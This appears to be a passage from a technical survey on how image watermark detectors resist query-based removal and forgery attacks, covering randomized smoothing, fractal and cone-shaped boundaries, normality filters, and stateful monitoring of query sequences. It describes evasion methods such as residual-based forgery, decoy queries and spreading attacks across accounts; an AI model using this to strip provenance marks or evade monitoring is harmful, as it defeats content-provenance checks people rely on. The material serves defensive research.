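| Size of change R | Share of noisy copies that may fall below the threshold | The guarantee covers changes with a PSNR above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 30.9% | 72.9 dB |
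| σ | 15.9% | 66.9 dB |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 60.9 dB |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 57.4 dB |

The guarantee holds however many queries attackers send, even if they know the message, both networks and the smoothing process, but it covers only tiny changes. Jiang and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image and a confidence level of 99.9%, which limits R to about 3.2σ because 10,000 samples can't rule out failures rarer than about 7 in 10,000. In the example, this limit corresponds to 57 dB. An attacker who accepts 40 dB can make changes seven times as large, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

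The guarantee from adding noise to pixels doesn't cover rotation, cropping or shifting, which alter many pixel values but hardly change what people see. Zhang and colleagues extended smoothing to some of these edits. They describe a rotation, shift or stretch with six coefficients, add noise to those coefficients instead of the pixels, and prove that the detector's verdict can't change if the edit stays within a certain limit. They treat changes to pixel values and changes to pixel positions in separate proofs, so neither proof covers an attacker who combines the two.

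Smoothing also takes a lot of computation because the detector has to run once for each noisy copy. Jiang and colleagues cut the number of copies from 10,000 to 100 in their attack tests to save computation. Even with 100 copies per image, a service that checked a billion images a day would run its decoder 100 billion times a day. A large σ also reduces accuracy because the noise makes the decoder misread the message, while a small σ gives only a small R. Training the networks on noisy images reduced this tradeoff but didn't remove it.

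In practice, smoothing gave more protection than the proof guarantees. At JPEG qualities from 99 down to 20, the smoothed detector missed almost no marks, while the original missed up to 25%. A query attack with a fixed number of queries still removed every mark, but it had to damage the images more.

### Why a sturdy mark can be easier to forge

Zhang and colleagues found that robust training can make watermarks easier to forge. An attacker can filter one marked image to estimate its residual, the difference between the marked image and the original. A decoder trained to read damaged messages can often read the message from this residual alone. The attacker can then forge the mark by adding the residual to another picture, without querying the detector.

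Images forged this way had clearly higher bit accuracy when the networks had undergone robust training. The team also measured the correlation between differences in residuals and differences in messages in StegaStamp. It was already 0.95 without robust training, and rose to 0.96 with simulated distortions and 0.97 with training for smoothing. This small increase suggests that most of the weakness existed before robust training. To address it, they added a loss term that rewards the encoder when the decoder can read the message from the marked image but not from the residual. They report that this greatly reduces forgery without making the mark less robust.

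In *Neural Watermarking*, Tarhini, Noirault and colleagues tested Watermark Anything, a neural watermark from Meta's researchers. They call some of their tests oracle attacks, but they gave the attacker the embedder as well as the detector. They found that the mark consists of nearly periodic patterns, with 99.6% of its variance in a single colour component. When they estimated and subtracted the pattern in 1,000 images, the detector found the mark in only 25% of them, and the average PSNR was above 35 dB.

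Forgery worked even better. It made the detector accept every unmarked image at an average of 46.2 dB, compared with about 36.9 dB for the system's own embedder, so the forged mark was less visible than the real one. An attacker with one marked image and no access to the system did almost as well, with 45.6 dB for forgery, provided that all the images carried the same message. Tarhini and colleagues blame the lack of a secret key. If the networks are trained for robustness and nothing varies from one owner to the next, they can learn a conspicuous, regular pattern that anyone can copy.

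### Fractal boundaries

The other way to make a detector sturdier is to change the shape of its decision boundary. An attacker can learn a flat boundary from only about N points and a quadratic one from about N², which is harder but still possible. In *Secure Detection of Public Watermarks with Fractal Decision Boundaries*, Mansour and Tewfik (2002) proposed a fractal boundary, which no short list of numbers can describe.

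Mansour and Tewfik's detector divides the watermark's values between two groups and calculates a correlation score for each. On a chart of the two scores, unmarked images cluster around (0, 0) and marked ones around (1, 1), and an ordinary detector would separate the clusters with a straight line. They replace the line with a zigzag, then replace each straight piece of the zigzag with a smaller zigzag, and so on. The resulting curve is secret. Unlike Linnartz and van Dijk's random band, the curve always gives the same result for the same image. But it has no definite slope at any point, so an attacker who tries to measure the slope with tiny steps gets no useful result.

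The calculated error rates stayed close to those of the best possible detector, particularly when the zigzags were small. The detector was not tested against any attacks.

Tondi and colleagues' objection applies here too. Because the curve stays within a strip around the original line, an attacker who takes bigger steps can follow its general outline, or envelope. Suppose that in the 512 by 512 example the boundary deviates from the threshold by up to 0.1 on either side. An attacker who heads for the far edge of the strip then has to change each pixel by 0.64 grey levels instead of 0.54, which lowers the PSNR from 53.5 to 52.0 dB, a difference nobody would see.

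Mansour and Tewfik recognised part of this problem, writing that the zigzags must be large enough that the old boundary no longer approximates the new one well, yet small enough to avoid excessive distortion. These requirements conflict because small zigzags leave the old boundary a good approximation. The blind Newton attack has succeeded against fractal boundaries. A jagged edge can force the attacker to make more queries, but it adds little to the distance the attacker has to cover.

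### The cones of Broken Arrows

Broken Arrows, the scheme tested in the second BOWS contest, gains distance from the overall shape of the marked region. Teddy Furon and Patrick Bas described it in *Broken Arrows* (2008). The detector converts the image into wavelet coefficients, which record detail at different scales, and uses a secret key to reduce them to a short vector r of M numbers. It then compares the direction of r with a secret direction k of length 1:

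cos θ = |r · k| / ‖r‖

The detector classifies an image as marked if the angle θ between its coefficient vector and k is small enough. The marked region is therefore a high-dimensional cone, or hypercone, around k. A simple contrast change multiplies all the coefficients by the same factor, which leaves the angle unchanged.

In many dimensions, a detector can use a wide cone that unmarked images almost never fall inside, while a marked image near the axis is a long way from the edge. Gesny and Giboulot give the false-alarm rate as 1 − I(1/2, (M − 1)/2), where M is the number of dimensions, I is the regularised incomplete beta function evaluated at cos² θ, and θ is the angle between the cone's axis and its edge. With M = 128, a rate of one in a million allows an angle of about 65 degrees. A cone that wide, counted in both directions from its tip, would contain more than half of all possible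 directions in three dimensions, but it contains only one in a million in 128 dimensions.

The scheme uses several cones. The embedder picks the one closest to the image's vector and pushes the vector as far inside as the distortion limit allows. Furon and Bas also sculpted and randomised the edges of the cones, with irregularities called "snake traps". In tests on 2,000 images, with marks at 43 dB and a false-alarm rate below three in a million, they found the scheme's robustness to ordinary image processing promising.

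Cones also have weaknesses. *Reverse-engineering a detector with false alarms* (2007) describes attackers who look for inputs that are as far as possible from the marked image but that the detector still accepts. For some shapes of region, attackers can work out the detector's parameters from such inputs, and a plain cone contains plenty of them because it extends without limit. *Towards transformation-resilient provenance detection of digital media* (2020) points out that Broken Arrows also fails to withstand rotation and cropping. According to *Better security levels for broken arrows*, the scheme became insecure in the later stages of the contest, once attackers could study many pictures marked with the same key. Quiring and colleagues also attacked it, using a neural network trained to imitate the detector.

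### Comparing the old design with current networks

In May 2026, Gesny and Giboulot compared Broken Arrows with two neural watermarks, VideoSeal and TrustMark. They used 200 photographs of 1024 by 1024 pixels, scaled every mark to 42 dB and set every detector to a false-alarm rate of one in a million. VideoSeal and TrustMark normally decode messages of 256 and 100 bits, respectively. To make the comparison fair, they applied the same cone test used for Broken Arrows to the vector of each decoder's raw outputs.

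The first attacker had 2,000 yes-or-no queries per image and used CGBA, a method designed for boundaries that look flat at close range. To succeed on every image, the attacker had to make changes more than five times as large to remove Broken Arrows, the older mark, as to remove the neural systems' marks, a gap of nearly 15 dB.

The result surprised Gesny and Giboulot because Broken Arrows fits the attack's assumptions well. They noticed that the attack's first boundary points were further from the marked image than with VideoSeal, which slows the rest of the attack. They suspect that the shape of a neural detector's boundary makes a good starting point easier to find.

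A second attacker knew everything about the detector. This attacker could remove the neural systems' marks with changes close to 60 dB, equivalent to altering one pixel value in 15 by a single grey level. Removing the Broken Arrows mark took larger changes, at about 40 dB, even though the attacker also had its secret key. The marks themselves were at 42 dB, so the changes needed were about an eighth the size of the mark for the neural systems and a quarter larger than the mark for Broken Arrows.

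This second test helps explain the first. An attacker limited to queries can't do better than the best possible attack with the key, so even unlimited queries should leave Broken Arrows at around 40 dB. Since the gap is at least as wide when the attacker knows everything, most of the advantage seems to come from distance rather than secrecy.

VideoSeal did better against attackers who had no access to the detector and would accept a PSNR below 35 dB. Some of these attackers passed the image through another neural network, which removed the medium-sized detail where Broken Arrows hides much of its mark. TrustMark, unlike VideoSeal and Broken Arrows, also failed under very strong JPEG compression.

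The comparison leaves out several things that matter in practice. Gesny and Giboulot didn't test crops or rotations, which modern systems usually withstand but Broken Arrows on its own doesn't. They argue that designers can add protection against such edits to any scheme, for example by dividing the image into patches. They also drew a new key for every image, so the test didn't cover the known flaw of reusing one key. They used VideoSeal and TrustMark as published, without training either against the query attack. Adversarial training might therefore narrow the 15 dB gap, though the 2023 experiments on HiDDeN give little reason to expect it to close the gap entirely.

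## Refusing to judge inputs that do not look like ordinary media

Robust training and better geometry change the boundary near marked images, but the boundary also runs through parts of the space that contain no ordinary pictures. Attackers can use those parts too, because a query image doesn't have to look like anything. The blind Newton attack, for instance, starts from a point on the boundary, which it can find by moving in a random direction or by turning more and more pixels grey. In the 512 by 512 example, a random direction typically reaches the boundary only after changes of about 275 grey levels per pixel, so the query is a picture of noise. Honest users have no reason to send such a picture, so giving no useful answer to it would deprive the attacker of a starting point without affecting them.

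### Adding a model of normal inputs

A two-class classifier assigns every possible input to one of its classes, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Training doesn't penalise how it classifies those unfamiliar inputs, so their labels are more or less arbitrary. A spammer may only need to alter an email until it is unlike the training data and happens to be classified as legitimate. A one-class classifier avoids this problem by learning a closed boundary around examples of a single class and rejecting everything outside it. However, it makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs because it isn't trained on the other class.

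*One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that runs a two-class classifier alongside two one-class classifiers, one trained on legitimate inputs and one on malicious inputs. A final one-class classifier takes the three scores and accepts only combinations that are typical of legitimate inputs. In tests on spam and on PDF files carrying malware, the system was about as accurate as a two-class classifier when nobody attacked it. Its detection rate fell as attackers changed more words or added more keywords, but more slowly than the two-class classifier's.

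### A one-and-a-half-class watermark detector

Quiring and colleagues built a simpler version for watermarks. The defender takes a marked image and produces harmless variations of it by adding noise, removing noise, compressing it, and changing its brightness and contrast. When somebody submits an image x, the detector measures its average distance to the k nearest variations:

d(x) = (‖z₁ − x‖ + … + ‖z_k − x‖) / (k · D)

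Here z₁ to z_k are the nearest variations, ‖z − x‖ is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels, and D is the largest possible distance between two images. Quiring and colleagues set k to 3. If d(x) is below a threshold δ, the image counts as normal and the ordinary two-class detector classifies it. Otherwise, the detector returns a random answer. Unlike the random band around the detection threshold, this method does not affect a normal-looking image with a weak mark, even if its score is at the detection threshold.

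They tested the defence on 50 photographs, converted to greyscale and cropped to 128 by 128 pixels, with a linear watermark and therefore a flat boundary. The attacker used the blind Newton attack. To estimate the harm to honest users, they submitted harmless variations left out of the model and counted how many the detector treated as abnormal. The second column of the table converts each threshold into a typical difference per pixel, 255 · δ.

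| Threshold δ | Typical difference allowed, in grey levels | Images from which the attack removed the mark | Harmless variations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 100% | – |
| 0.46 | 117 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.31 | 79 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.23 | 59 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.18 | 46 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.12 | 31 | 0% | 0.14% |
| 0.03 | 8 | 0% | 2.27% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0% | 4.47% |

At 0.23 and 0.18, the defence stopped every attack and rejected no harmless variations. The random answers prevented the attack from converging on the watermark pattern. The test used only 50 images, however, so 6% is three images, and an attack with a true success rate of 4% would fail on all 50 about 13% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that the defence works far better than none against this attack, but not that 0.23 is safer than 0.31.

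Lower thresholds reject more of honest users' images. At a rejection rate of 0.14%, a detector that receives a billion harmless images a day would reject 1.4 million of them. *Fraternal Twins*, the earlier version of Quiring and colleagues' paper, also warns that if the model is too tight, the attack ends at the edge of the normal region instead of at the watermark boundary, and the attacked image looks better. Just beyond this edge, the detector returns "not marked" half the time, whatever the image contains. At a threshold of 0.02, the edge is only about five grey levels per pixel from the nearest variations, so an attacker could cross it without much visible damage.

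### Attackers who know about the normal region

Quiring and colleagues adapted an attack to another defence in the same paper, but not to this one. Judging by the thresholds, an adapted attack would probably do better. At a threshold of 0.18, the normal region includes images that differ from the nearest variations by 46 grey levels per pixel, a PSNR of about 15 dB. In the 512 by 512 example, the boundary is only half a grey level per pixel from the marked image, so a large piece of it would lie inside a normal region of that size, where the detector answers truthfully. If the boundary is flat, that piece has the same slope as the rest.

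The attacker still needs a starting point. A heavily compressed copy can provide one, as in Jiang and colleagues' attack on HiDDeN, and a model of normal images has to accept compressed images. Once the attacker reaches the detector's decision boundary, the changes in the remaining probes can be small enough to look ordinary.

In *Improving the Security of Image Manipulation Detection*, Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi (2019) tested a one-and-a-half-class system against attackers who had complete knowledge of it. The system looked for signs that somebody had resized a photograph, smoothed it with a median filter or enhanced its contrast, rather than for watermarks. They used the four-classifier design of Biggio and colleagues and trained it on a large collection of camera photographs, so it didn't depend on variations of one known image. Without attacks, it was almost as accurate as the two-class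 classifier. A one-class classifier trained on untouched photographs did much worse on compressed images. After JPEG compression at quality 85, it was right 71% of the time in the resizing task, compared with 88% for the combined system.

Attacks aimed at the two-class classifier always fooled it but never fooled the combined system. When Barni and colleagues attacked the combined system directly, they succeeded on all 100 images in each task. The table gives the mean squared change each attack needed, with the equivalent PSNR.

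| Manipulation to hide | Attack on the two-class classifier | Attack on the combined system |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing | 0.10 (58.1 dB) | 0.17 (55.8 dB) |
| Median filtering | 0.22 (54.7 dB) | 0.60 (50.3 dB) |
| Contrast enhancement | 0.27 (53.8 dB) | 0.43 (51.8 dB) |

The defence forced the attacker to make larger changes, but they were still far too small to see. The attack fooled each of the two one-class classifiers in the first stage on less than a quarter of the images. It succeeded mainly by pushing the two-class score so far in the wrong direction that the final classifier accepted the combined scores. An attacker limited to queries would probably need larger changes, since this attacker could calculate the best direction directly.

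### Giving wrong answers to unfamiliar queries

Researchers who protect classifiers from theft have developed the same idea further. In model stealing, also called model extraction, the attacker trains a clone on the classifier's answers. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, noticed that the attacks of the time relied on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the classifier's training data, because the attackers didn't have enough realistic data. Their defence combines two models:

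answer = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · f̂(x)

Here f is the real classifier and f̂ is a second model trained to give wrong answers. The weight α rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1 as f becomes less confident about its most likely class. The defence also trains f to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images, to make this confidence more informative. It lowered the accuracy of clones by up to 40% and reduced accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) instead trains the classifier itself to return uninformative answers to unfamiliar inputs, but it also assumes that attackers' queries come from a different distribution.

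A watermark detector needs a measure of normality separate from its confidence, such as the distance to known variations. Because the detector has only two classes, low confidence usually means the input is near the boundary, so copying the confidence test would produce something much like the random band.

Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence did badly against a later attack that tolerates wrong answers. In *Black-Box Dissector*, Wang and colleagues (2021) cloned a CIFAR-10 classifier with 30,000 queries, using ordinary photographs from ImageNet and receiving only the most likely class. Their clone was 80.5% accurate without the defence and 74.4% accurate with the defence at its strictest setting, which also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 91.6% to 85.1%. The same setting reduced the accuracy of a clone made with an older attack, KnockoffNets, from 74.4% to 55.0%.

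Much of the difference came from a training step that averages the clone's predictions over copies of an image with random patches erased. This stops the clone from memorising individual wrong answers. Without this step, its accuracy under the defence was only 61.8%. An attacker can therefore average out some of the errors in misleading answers to unfamiliar inputs, just as with random answers near the boundary.

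### Probing with generated images

Filters have more trouble detecting an attacker who sends only plausible images, and generative models can now supply these in any quantity. Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, steal classifiers by searching the internal representation of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for pictures that the target classifier is unsure about. They then query small variations of those pictures to learn how the classifier's boundary slopes. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 84.9% of the time in a test on CIFAR-10. A nearest-neighbour filter, similar in principle to the distance test of Quiring and colleagues, reduced this only to 68.2% and lowered accuracy for honest users by 3.5%. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) reports that an attacker can use generated images to train a substitute for a classifier with few queries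 and no real data.

Realistic queries do not necessarily make an attack slower. *Take Fake as Real* (2024) presents an attack on detectors that recognise AI-generated images without a watermark. Although the attack is designed to produce realistic results, it needed an average of 119 to 167 queries per image against one detector, fewer than any of the three older attacks in the comparison. *LiBRA* (2026) applies a related approach to watermarks. It searches a generative model's internal representation and queries the detector with the resulting images, looking for one that passes as unmarked but looks identical to the original.

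An image that looks natural to people may still contain statistical traces of processing, and a filter could look for those. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) trained neural networks to recognise the outputs of six watermark-removal methods. With the threshold set to misclassify about 1% of clean images, each network caught at least 99% of the outputs of the method it was trained on. They also individually checked 750 outputs from five of the methods, and only one had lost its watermark, stayed close enough to the original and escaped recognition.

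This is encouraging for a defender who knows which removal method to expect, but Goonatilake and Ateniese tested finished outputs, not the queries an attacker makes along the way. Ordinary recompression also weakened the test. For UnMarker, one of the six methods, the network caught only 70% of the recompressed outputs at the same error rate. When an attacker adjusted the outputs of another method, CtrlRegen+, to evade a fixed network, 99.97% of them got past it. A newly trained network then separated these outputs from clean images perfectly, so the defender can catch up by retraining, at least until the attacker adapts again. Goonatilake and Ateniese also show that, in an idealised model, a removal method can leave no trace.

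### Deciding what is normal for a public service

Quiring and colleagues' detector needs stored variations of each marked image that an attacker might submit. A copyright owner with a small catalogue could prepare them, but a service open to the public can receive any image. An unrelated holiday photograph would be far from every stored variation, so the detector would answer at random and wrongly call it marked half the time. The service would have to answer "not marked" or decline to judge. A company that could compare every upload with copies of everything it had generated would also have less need for a watermark, since the comparison alone would identify many of its images.

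Using a general model of normal media avoids the need for stored copies, but requires a boundary between ordinary media and everything else. Barni and colleagues say that a classifier trained on photographs would answer almost at random on images such as line drawings and cartoons. A public detector will receive many of these, along with screenshots and partly AI-edited pictures, and a refusal doesn't help someone who wants to know where a picture came from. Even light AI processing can set off a filter. When Goonatilake and Ateniese ran harmless images through weak versions of the processing used in five removal methods, their networks wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 4% of them.

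The service must also be able to see the inputs it is judging. To protect users' privacy, *VOW* (2026) proposes a way to check text for a watermark without revealing the text to the company that runs the detector. This also prevents the company from inspecting queries for signs of an attack.

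## Watching the sequence of queries for signs of an attack

A filter that checks each picture separately can miss an attacker whose pictures all look ordinary. The service may still detect the attacker by comparing the pictures, because finding the detector's decision boundary takes many closely related queries, which honest users seldom send.

Barni, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues (2014), in *Are you threatening me?*, applied this idea to watermarks. They left the detector as it was and added a second test, which checks whether recent queries look like an oracle attack. Quiring and colleagues write the combination as

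answer = ψ(g(xₜ), m(xₜ, xₜ₋₁, …, xₜ₋ₗ))

Here g(xₜ) is the detector's result for the latest query, and m is the second test, which checks that query and the l queries before it. If m detects no attack, ψ returns g(xₜ). If it does detect one, the service can block the user, return misleading answers or switch to a detector with a more complicated boundary.

Honest users therefore get the same verdicts as before unless the second test wrongly flags them, whereas a random band causes extra errors for anyone whose image falls inside it. Tondi and colleagues add that randomizing a detector's answers never reveals that it is under attack.

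### Counting queries near the boundary

The more general of the two tests proposed in 2014 assumes only that an attacker has to send many queries close to the boundary. The detector already calculates a score for every input, so the test needs little extra work:

1. The defender chooses a margin on either side of the detection threshold.
2. The test counts how many recent queries had scores inside the margin.
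3. It raises an alarm if the count is higher than honest use would plausibly produce.

In the 512 by 512 example, suppose the margin extends 0.1 on each side of the 0.46 threshold, from 0.36 to 0.56. About one unmarked image in 9,000 scores within this margin, and intact marked images do so even less often. If users choose their images independently, the chance that three out of ten queries fall in the margin is about one in six billion. In a halving search between a marked and an unmarked image, nearly all queries after the first two fall in the margin. Real users would set off more alarms than this calculation suggests, because compression and editing can push a marked image's score into the margin.

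The 2014 analysis assumed that a batch of queries came either entirely from honest users or entirely from an attacker. In 2015 the same four researchers, Tondi and colleagues, let honest and malicious queries mix. They reported that the test is then sure to find an attack on a very large signal only if the number of malicious queries grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of values in the signal. For 262,144 values the logarithm is only about 12, but the result describes a trend and doesn't give the number of queries a particular detector would need to see.

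Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, object to a similar test for image classifiers. They argue that an attacker who reaches the boundary has probably almost succeeded. This objection is weaker when the attacker has to remove a watermark with almost no visible change to the image. Westfeld used about 100,000 queries per image in the BOWS contest, and a sensitivity attack makes most of its queries at the boundary, so an alarm after the first few dozen queries would have come early enough.

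### Finding queries that lie on a line

Most oracle attacks find the boundary by moving along a line between a marked and an unmarked input. Each query on the line is a weighted average of the two ends:

yᵢ = ψᵢ · y_marked + (1 − ψᵢ) · y_unmarked + noise

In this formula, ψᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1, and the noise comes from rounding. The second test looks for such queries by choosing between two hypotheses. The null hypothesis, H₀, is that honest users sent the whole batch, which may contain both marked and unmarked media. The alternative, H₁, is that the batch contains a line search.

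P_F is the probability that the test reports an attack when H₀ is true, and P_M is the probability that it misses an attack when H₁ is true. The defender sets a limit on P_F and then tries to minimize P_M. P_F is separate from the watermark detector's own false-alarm rate because it measures how often the test mistakes an honest user for an attacker.

The 2014 simulations used signals with 20,000 values and batches of just three queries. With P_F limited to about 10⁻²⁰, P_M was about 10⁻⁵⁰. These figures depend on the assumptions that signal values follow a Gaussian distribution and that honest queries are independent.

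An informed attacker can mix the useful queries with decoys, which are ordinary marked or unmarked inputs that reveal nothing about the boundary. The test must then identify which queries belong together. Tondi and colleagues calculate that trying every possible subset of a batch of 50 queries would take more than 892 years, even on a computer that solved a million of the necessary problems per second.

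Their 2017 paper avoids this search by using the covariance matrix of the batch. The detector first removes the part of each query that comes from the watermark. For every pair of queries, it then multiplies their matching values and takes the average. Unrelated queries have a covariance close to 0, while related ones don't. Suppose the first two queries are the ends of a line and the third is halfway between them. If the signal has a variance of 10 and the rounding noise a variance of 1, the expected matrix is:

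| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Query 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Query 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Subtracting half of query 1 and half of query 2 from query 3 cancels the signal and leaves only the noise. No combination of three independent queries does this. The matrix's smallest eigenvalue measures the effect, because it is the lowest variance that any weighted combination of the queries can have when the squares of the weights add up to 1. Tondi and colleagues tested this eigenvalue and two related measures:

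| Measure | Three honest queries | Three queries on a line |
|---|---|---|
| Determinant of the matrix | 1,000 | 100 |
| Sphericity: log of the determinant, adjusted for the average variance | 0 | −1.9 |
| Smallest eigenvalue | 10 | 0.65 |

In theory, adding decoys doesn't remove the small eigenvalue, because the three related queries are still in the batch. But the detector must estimate the matrix from a limited number of values, and its estimates get worse as the batch grows. For signals with 400 values and batches of 300 queries, a standard result on random matrices puts the smallest estimated eigenvalue of an honest batch at about 0.18 instead of 10. Three aligned queries lower it only to about 0.13. Tondi and colleagues could still detect three aligned queries among 297 decoys in simulations with these settings.

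Attacks were harder to detect with real photographs. Tondi and colleagues cut 1,338 pictures into small blocks to make the test difficult, and used batches of eight queries, four of them decoys. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 0.69 (no overlap), the smallest eigenvalue separated honest batches from attacks by 0.15 for blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and 0.26 for blocks of 64 by 64. The separation improved with block size, as the theory predicts, but the two kinds of batch still overlapped a good deal. Blocks with almost no texture also looked like attacks, so the researchers left out the flattest 5%.

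The limit on batch size also makes these tests harder to use on a busy service. A batch must contain fewer queries than the signal has values, since otherwise the estimated matrix has a zero eigenvalue even when every query is honest. The BOWS watermark used 49,152 values per image. A service that checked a billion images a day would receive that many queries in about four seconds, so an attacker could run a slower line search without ever having three queries in the same batch. The service would have to group queries by account or by content before testing them.

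### Protecting a decision tree in the same way

Quiring and colleagues adapted the boundary-counting test from watermarking to protect decision trees in machine learning from theft. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of comparisons, such as whether a wine's acidity exceeds a certain value, until it reaches an end point called a leaf. In a known attack, the attacker copies a tree from an online service that returns a confidence score with each answer. The attacker uses the score to identify which leaf an input reached, then finds the edges of each leaf with halving searches.

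The defence puts a margin inside the edges of every leaf of the decision tree, with a width based on the training data. It calculates the ratio of queries inside the margin to queries outside it for each leaf, then averages these ratios over the tree. It treats an average above 0.3 as an attack. The average for simulated honest users never exceeded 0.2.

Quiring and colleagues ran the attack on five datasets, first without a defence and then against a service that blocked the attacker after an alarm. They also tried an adapted attack that sent 40 decoys, chosen at random from the possible values, with every useful query.

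| Data | Leaves in the tree | Queries to copy the whole tree, no defence | Queries before blocking | Leaves copied | Queries with 40 decoys each | Leaves copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4.6 | 108 | 38 | 9% | 4,412 | 100% |
| Carseats | 13.2 | 871 | 148 | 20% | 15,156 | 46% |
| College | 18.8 | 2,216 | 244 | 10% | 8,974 | 8% |
| Orange Juice | 59.0 | 4,804 | 846 | 20% | 86,354 | 48% |
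| Wine Quality | 89.4 | 9,615 | 978 | 11% | 37,406 | 11% |

The figures are averages over five runs. Returning random answers after the alarm worked as well as blocking. The attack kept finding edges that didn't exist and had copied no more leaves when the researchers stopped it at a million queries.

On the Wine Quality data, the defence stopped the attack after about a tenth of the queries needed to copy the tree, when the attacker had recovered about a tenth of the leaves. The attacker still learned about as much per query as without the defence. Someone who could continue from a new account after each block would therefore need roughly ten accounts to copy the whole tree.

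Decoys worked poorly on the larger trees because the attacker didn't know which values were realistic and had to keep the ratio low in almost every leaf. They worked better when the attacker knew some of the training data. With half the data and 40 decoys per useful query, attackers copied 100% of the leaves on all five sets. With the same data but one decoy per useful query, they copied between 12% and 30%.

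A test based on the ratio of near to distant queries would probably protect a watermark detector less well than it protected these decision trees. Attackers can use any photograph as a realistic decoy, and they have only one boundary to keep in balance instead of dozens of leaves. Decoys can't lower a count of near queries that isn't divided by the total, but with such a count even an honest newspaper that checks thousands of images a day would eventually reach the limit.

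### Comparing queries with a record of earlier ones

Researchers separately developed a similar defence for image classifiers. Attackers send a classifier many slightly different versions of one picture, so a service can look for queries that resemble earlier ones. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the parts that these stateful defences share: a way of reducing each query to a few features, a store of past queries, and a similarity threshold. If a new query is too similar to a stored one, the service rejects it or bans the account.

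*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a defence that keeps a separate record of each user's queries. A neural network, trained to give similar pictures similar short lists of numbers even after a small shift or rotation, converts each query into such a list. The system then calculates the average distance between the new list and its k nearest neighbours in the user's record, and treats a small distance as a sign of an attack. When it detects an attack, the service cancels the account, either immediately or after a random number of further queries. The random delay makes it harder for the attacker to tell which query caused the ban.

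*Blacklight* (2020) criticises this design for clearing the record after each detection and catching only a small share of an attack's queries, so a persistent attacker with several accounts can continue. Blacklight instead keeps one record for all users. It rounds the pixel values, computes short fingerprints from many small stretches of the image, and looks for earlier queries that share many of them. In some tests it reduced the success rate of leading attacks to 0%.

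Those attackers didn't adapt to the defence. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) found that informed attackers could get past such systems. Each rejection or ban reveals something about where the similarity test draws its boundary, and attackers can use this to keep their queries just different enough to pass. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes this weakness to comparing queries one pair at a time, which is fragile against such attackers and also flags harmless queries that happen to look alike.

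In June 2026, Lee and colleagues added a check on how the classifier's scores change over time. Stills from a security camera resemble one another, but their scores vary without a pattern. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift. Their system collects groups of similar queries, using secret random rounding to make the comparison harder to evade. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test, checks whether its scores depend on earlier ones.

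They hid the first 50 queries of various attacks among 5,000 unrelated images and 2,000 camera stills. The table gives averages over five attacks.

| Defence | ImageNet: attack queries caught | ImageNet: harmless share of flagged queries | CIFAR-10: attack queries caught | CIFAR-10: harmless share of flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 91% | 42% | 97% | 31% |
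| Blacklight, tuned to this test | 54% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |

Most of Blacklight's mistakes involved the camera stills, so its figures would be better on traffic with fewer stills. The new system needed an average of 20 queries to detect an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet.

A watermark detector could use the same check on its own scores, even if it never shows them to users. However, the check relies on sequential queries. A batched attack can send its queries in any order, so the scores don't have to drift. Some attacks, such as the 30-query one by Jiang and colleagues, are also too short to catch in time.

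### False accusations, extra accounts and stored records

Attackers are rare, so even an accurate test can flag mostly honest users. Suppose one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and the test catches every attacker but wrongly flags one honest user in 1,000. It would then flag about 100 honest users for each attacker. Chen and colleagues set their threshold to flag 0.1% of a standard set of training images, and they acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate. At a billion queries a day, a rate of 0.1% would flag a million queries daily.

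That estimate also assumes that honest users send unrelated pictures. Someone who wants to know where a photograph came from may well check the original, a screenshot and a cropped copy. In the covariance example, two copies of one picture that differ only by noise with a variance of 1 give a smallest eigenvalue of about 0.49, which looks more suspicious than the line search's 0.65. A researcher who compresses an image more and more strongly to see when the watermark disappears would also produce drifting scores.

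Keeping one record for all accounts makes false alarms more likely. When a picture spreads on social media, thousands of strangers may submit slightly different copies of it, and the system could mistake them for one attacker. Keeping a separate record for each account avoids this but lets an attacker divide the work among accounts. Chen and colleagues therefore measure their defence by the number of accounts an attacker loses, assuming that each one requires something, such as a fee or a valid phone number. The strength of the defence then depends on how hard accounts are to get. If a service banned an account after every 45 queries, an attack of 100,000 queries would use up more than 2,000 accounts.

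When an alarm goes off, the system can block the user or return misleading answers. A blocked user knows that something has gone wrong and can complain. Misleading answers confuse attackers for longer, but an honest user under suspicion would receive wrong verdicts without any warning. An attacker could also provoke false alarms on purpose. Lee and colleagues consider an attacker who floods the system with similar but harmless queries to overwhelm it.

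All these defences require the service to keep a record of past queries. Chen and colleagues warn that keeping users' images longer than necessary creates a privacy risk, which is one reason they store short lists of numbers instead. These lists take up less space and reveal less than the images, but for the comparison to work, they must still show whether two people submitted similar pictures.

### When the service cannot see the query

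*VOW*, the April 2026 protocol for checking text without revealing it, removes the privacy risk but also prevents most monitoring of queries. Its watermark uses a secret key to assign a colour, green or red, to each combination of a token (a word or part of a word) and the two tokens before it. The language model favours green tokens, so marked text contains more of them than the half expected by chance.

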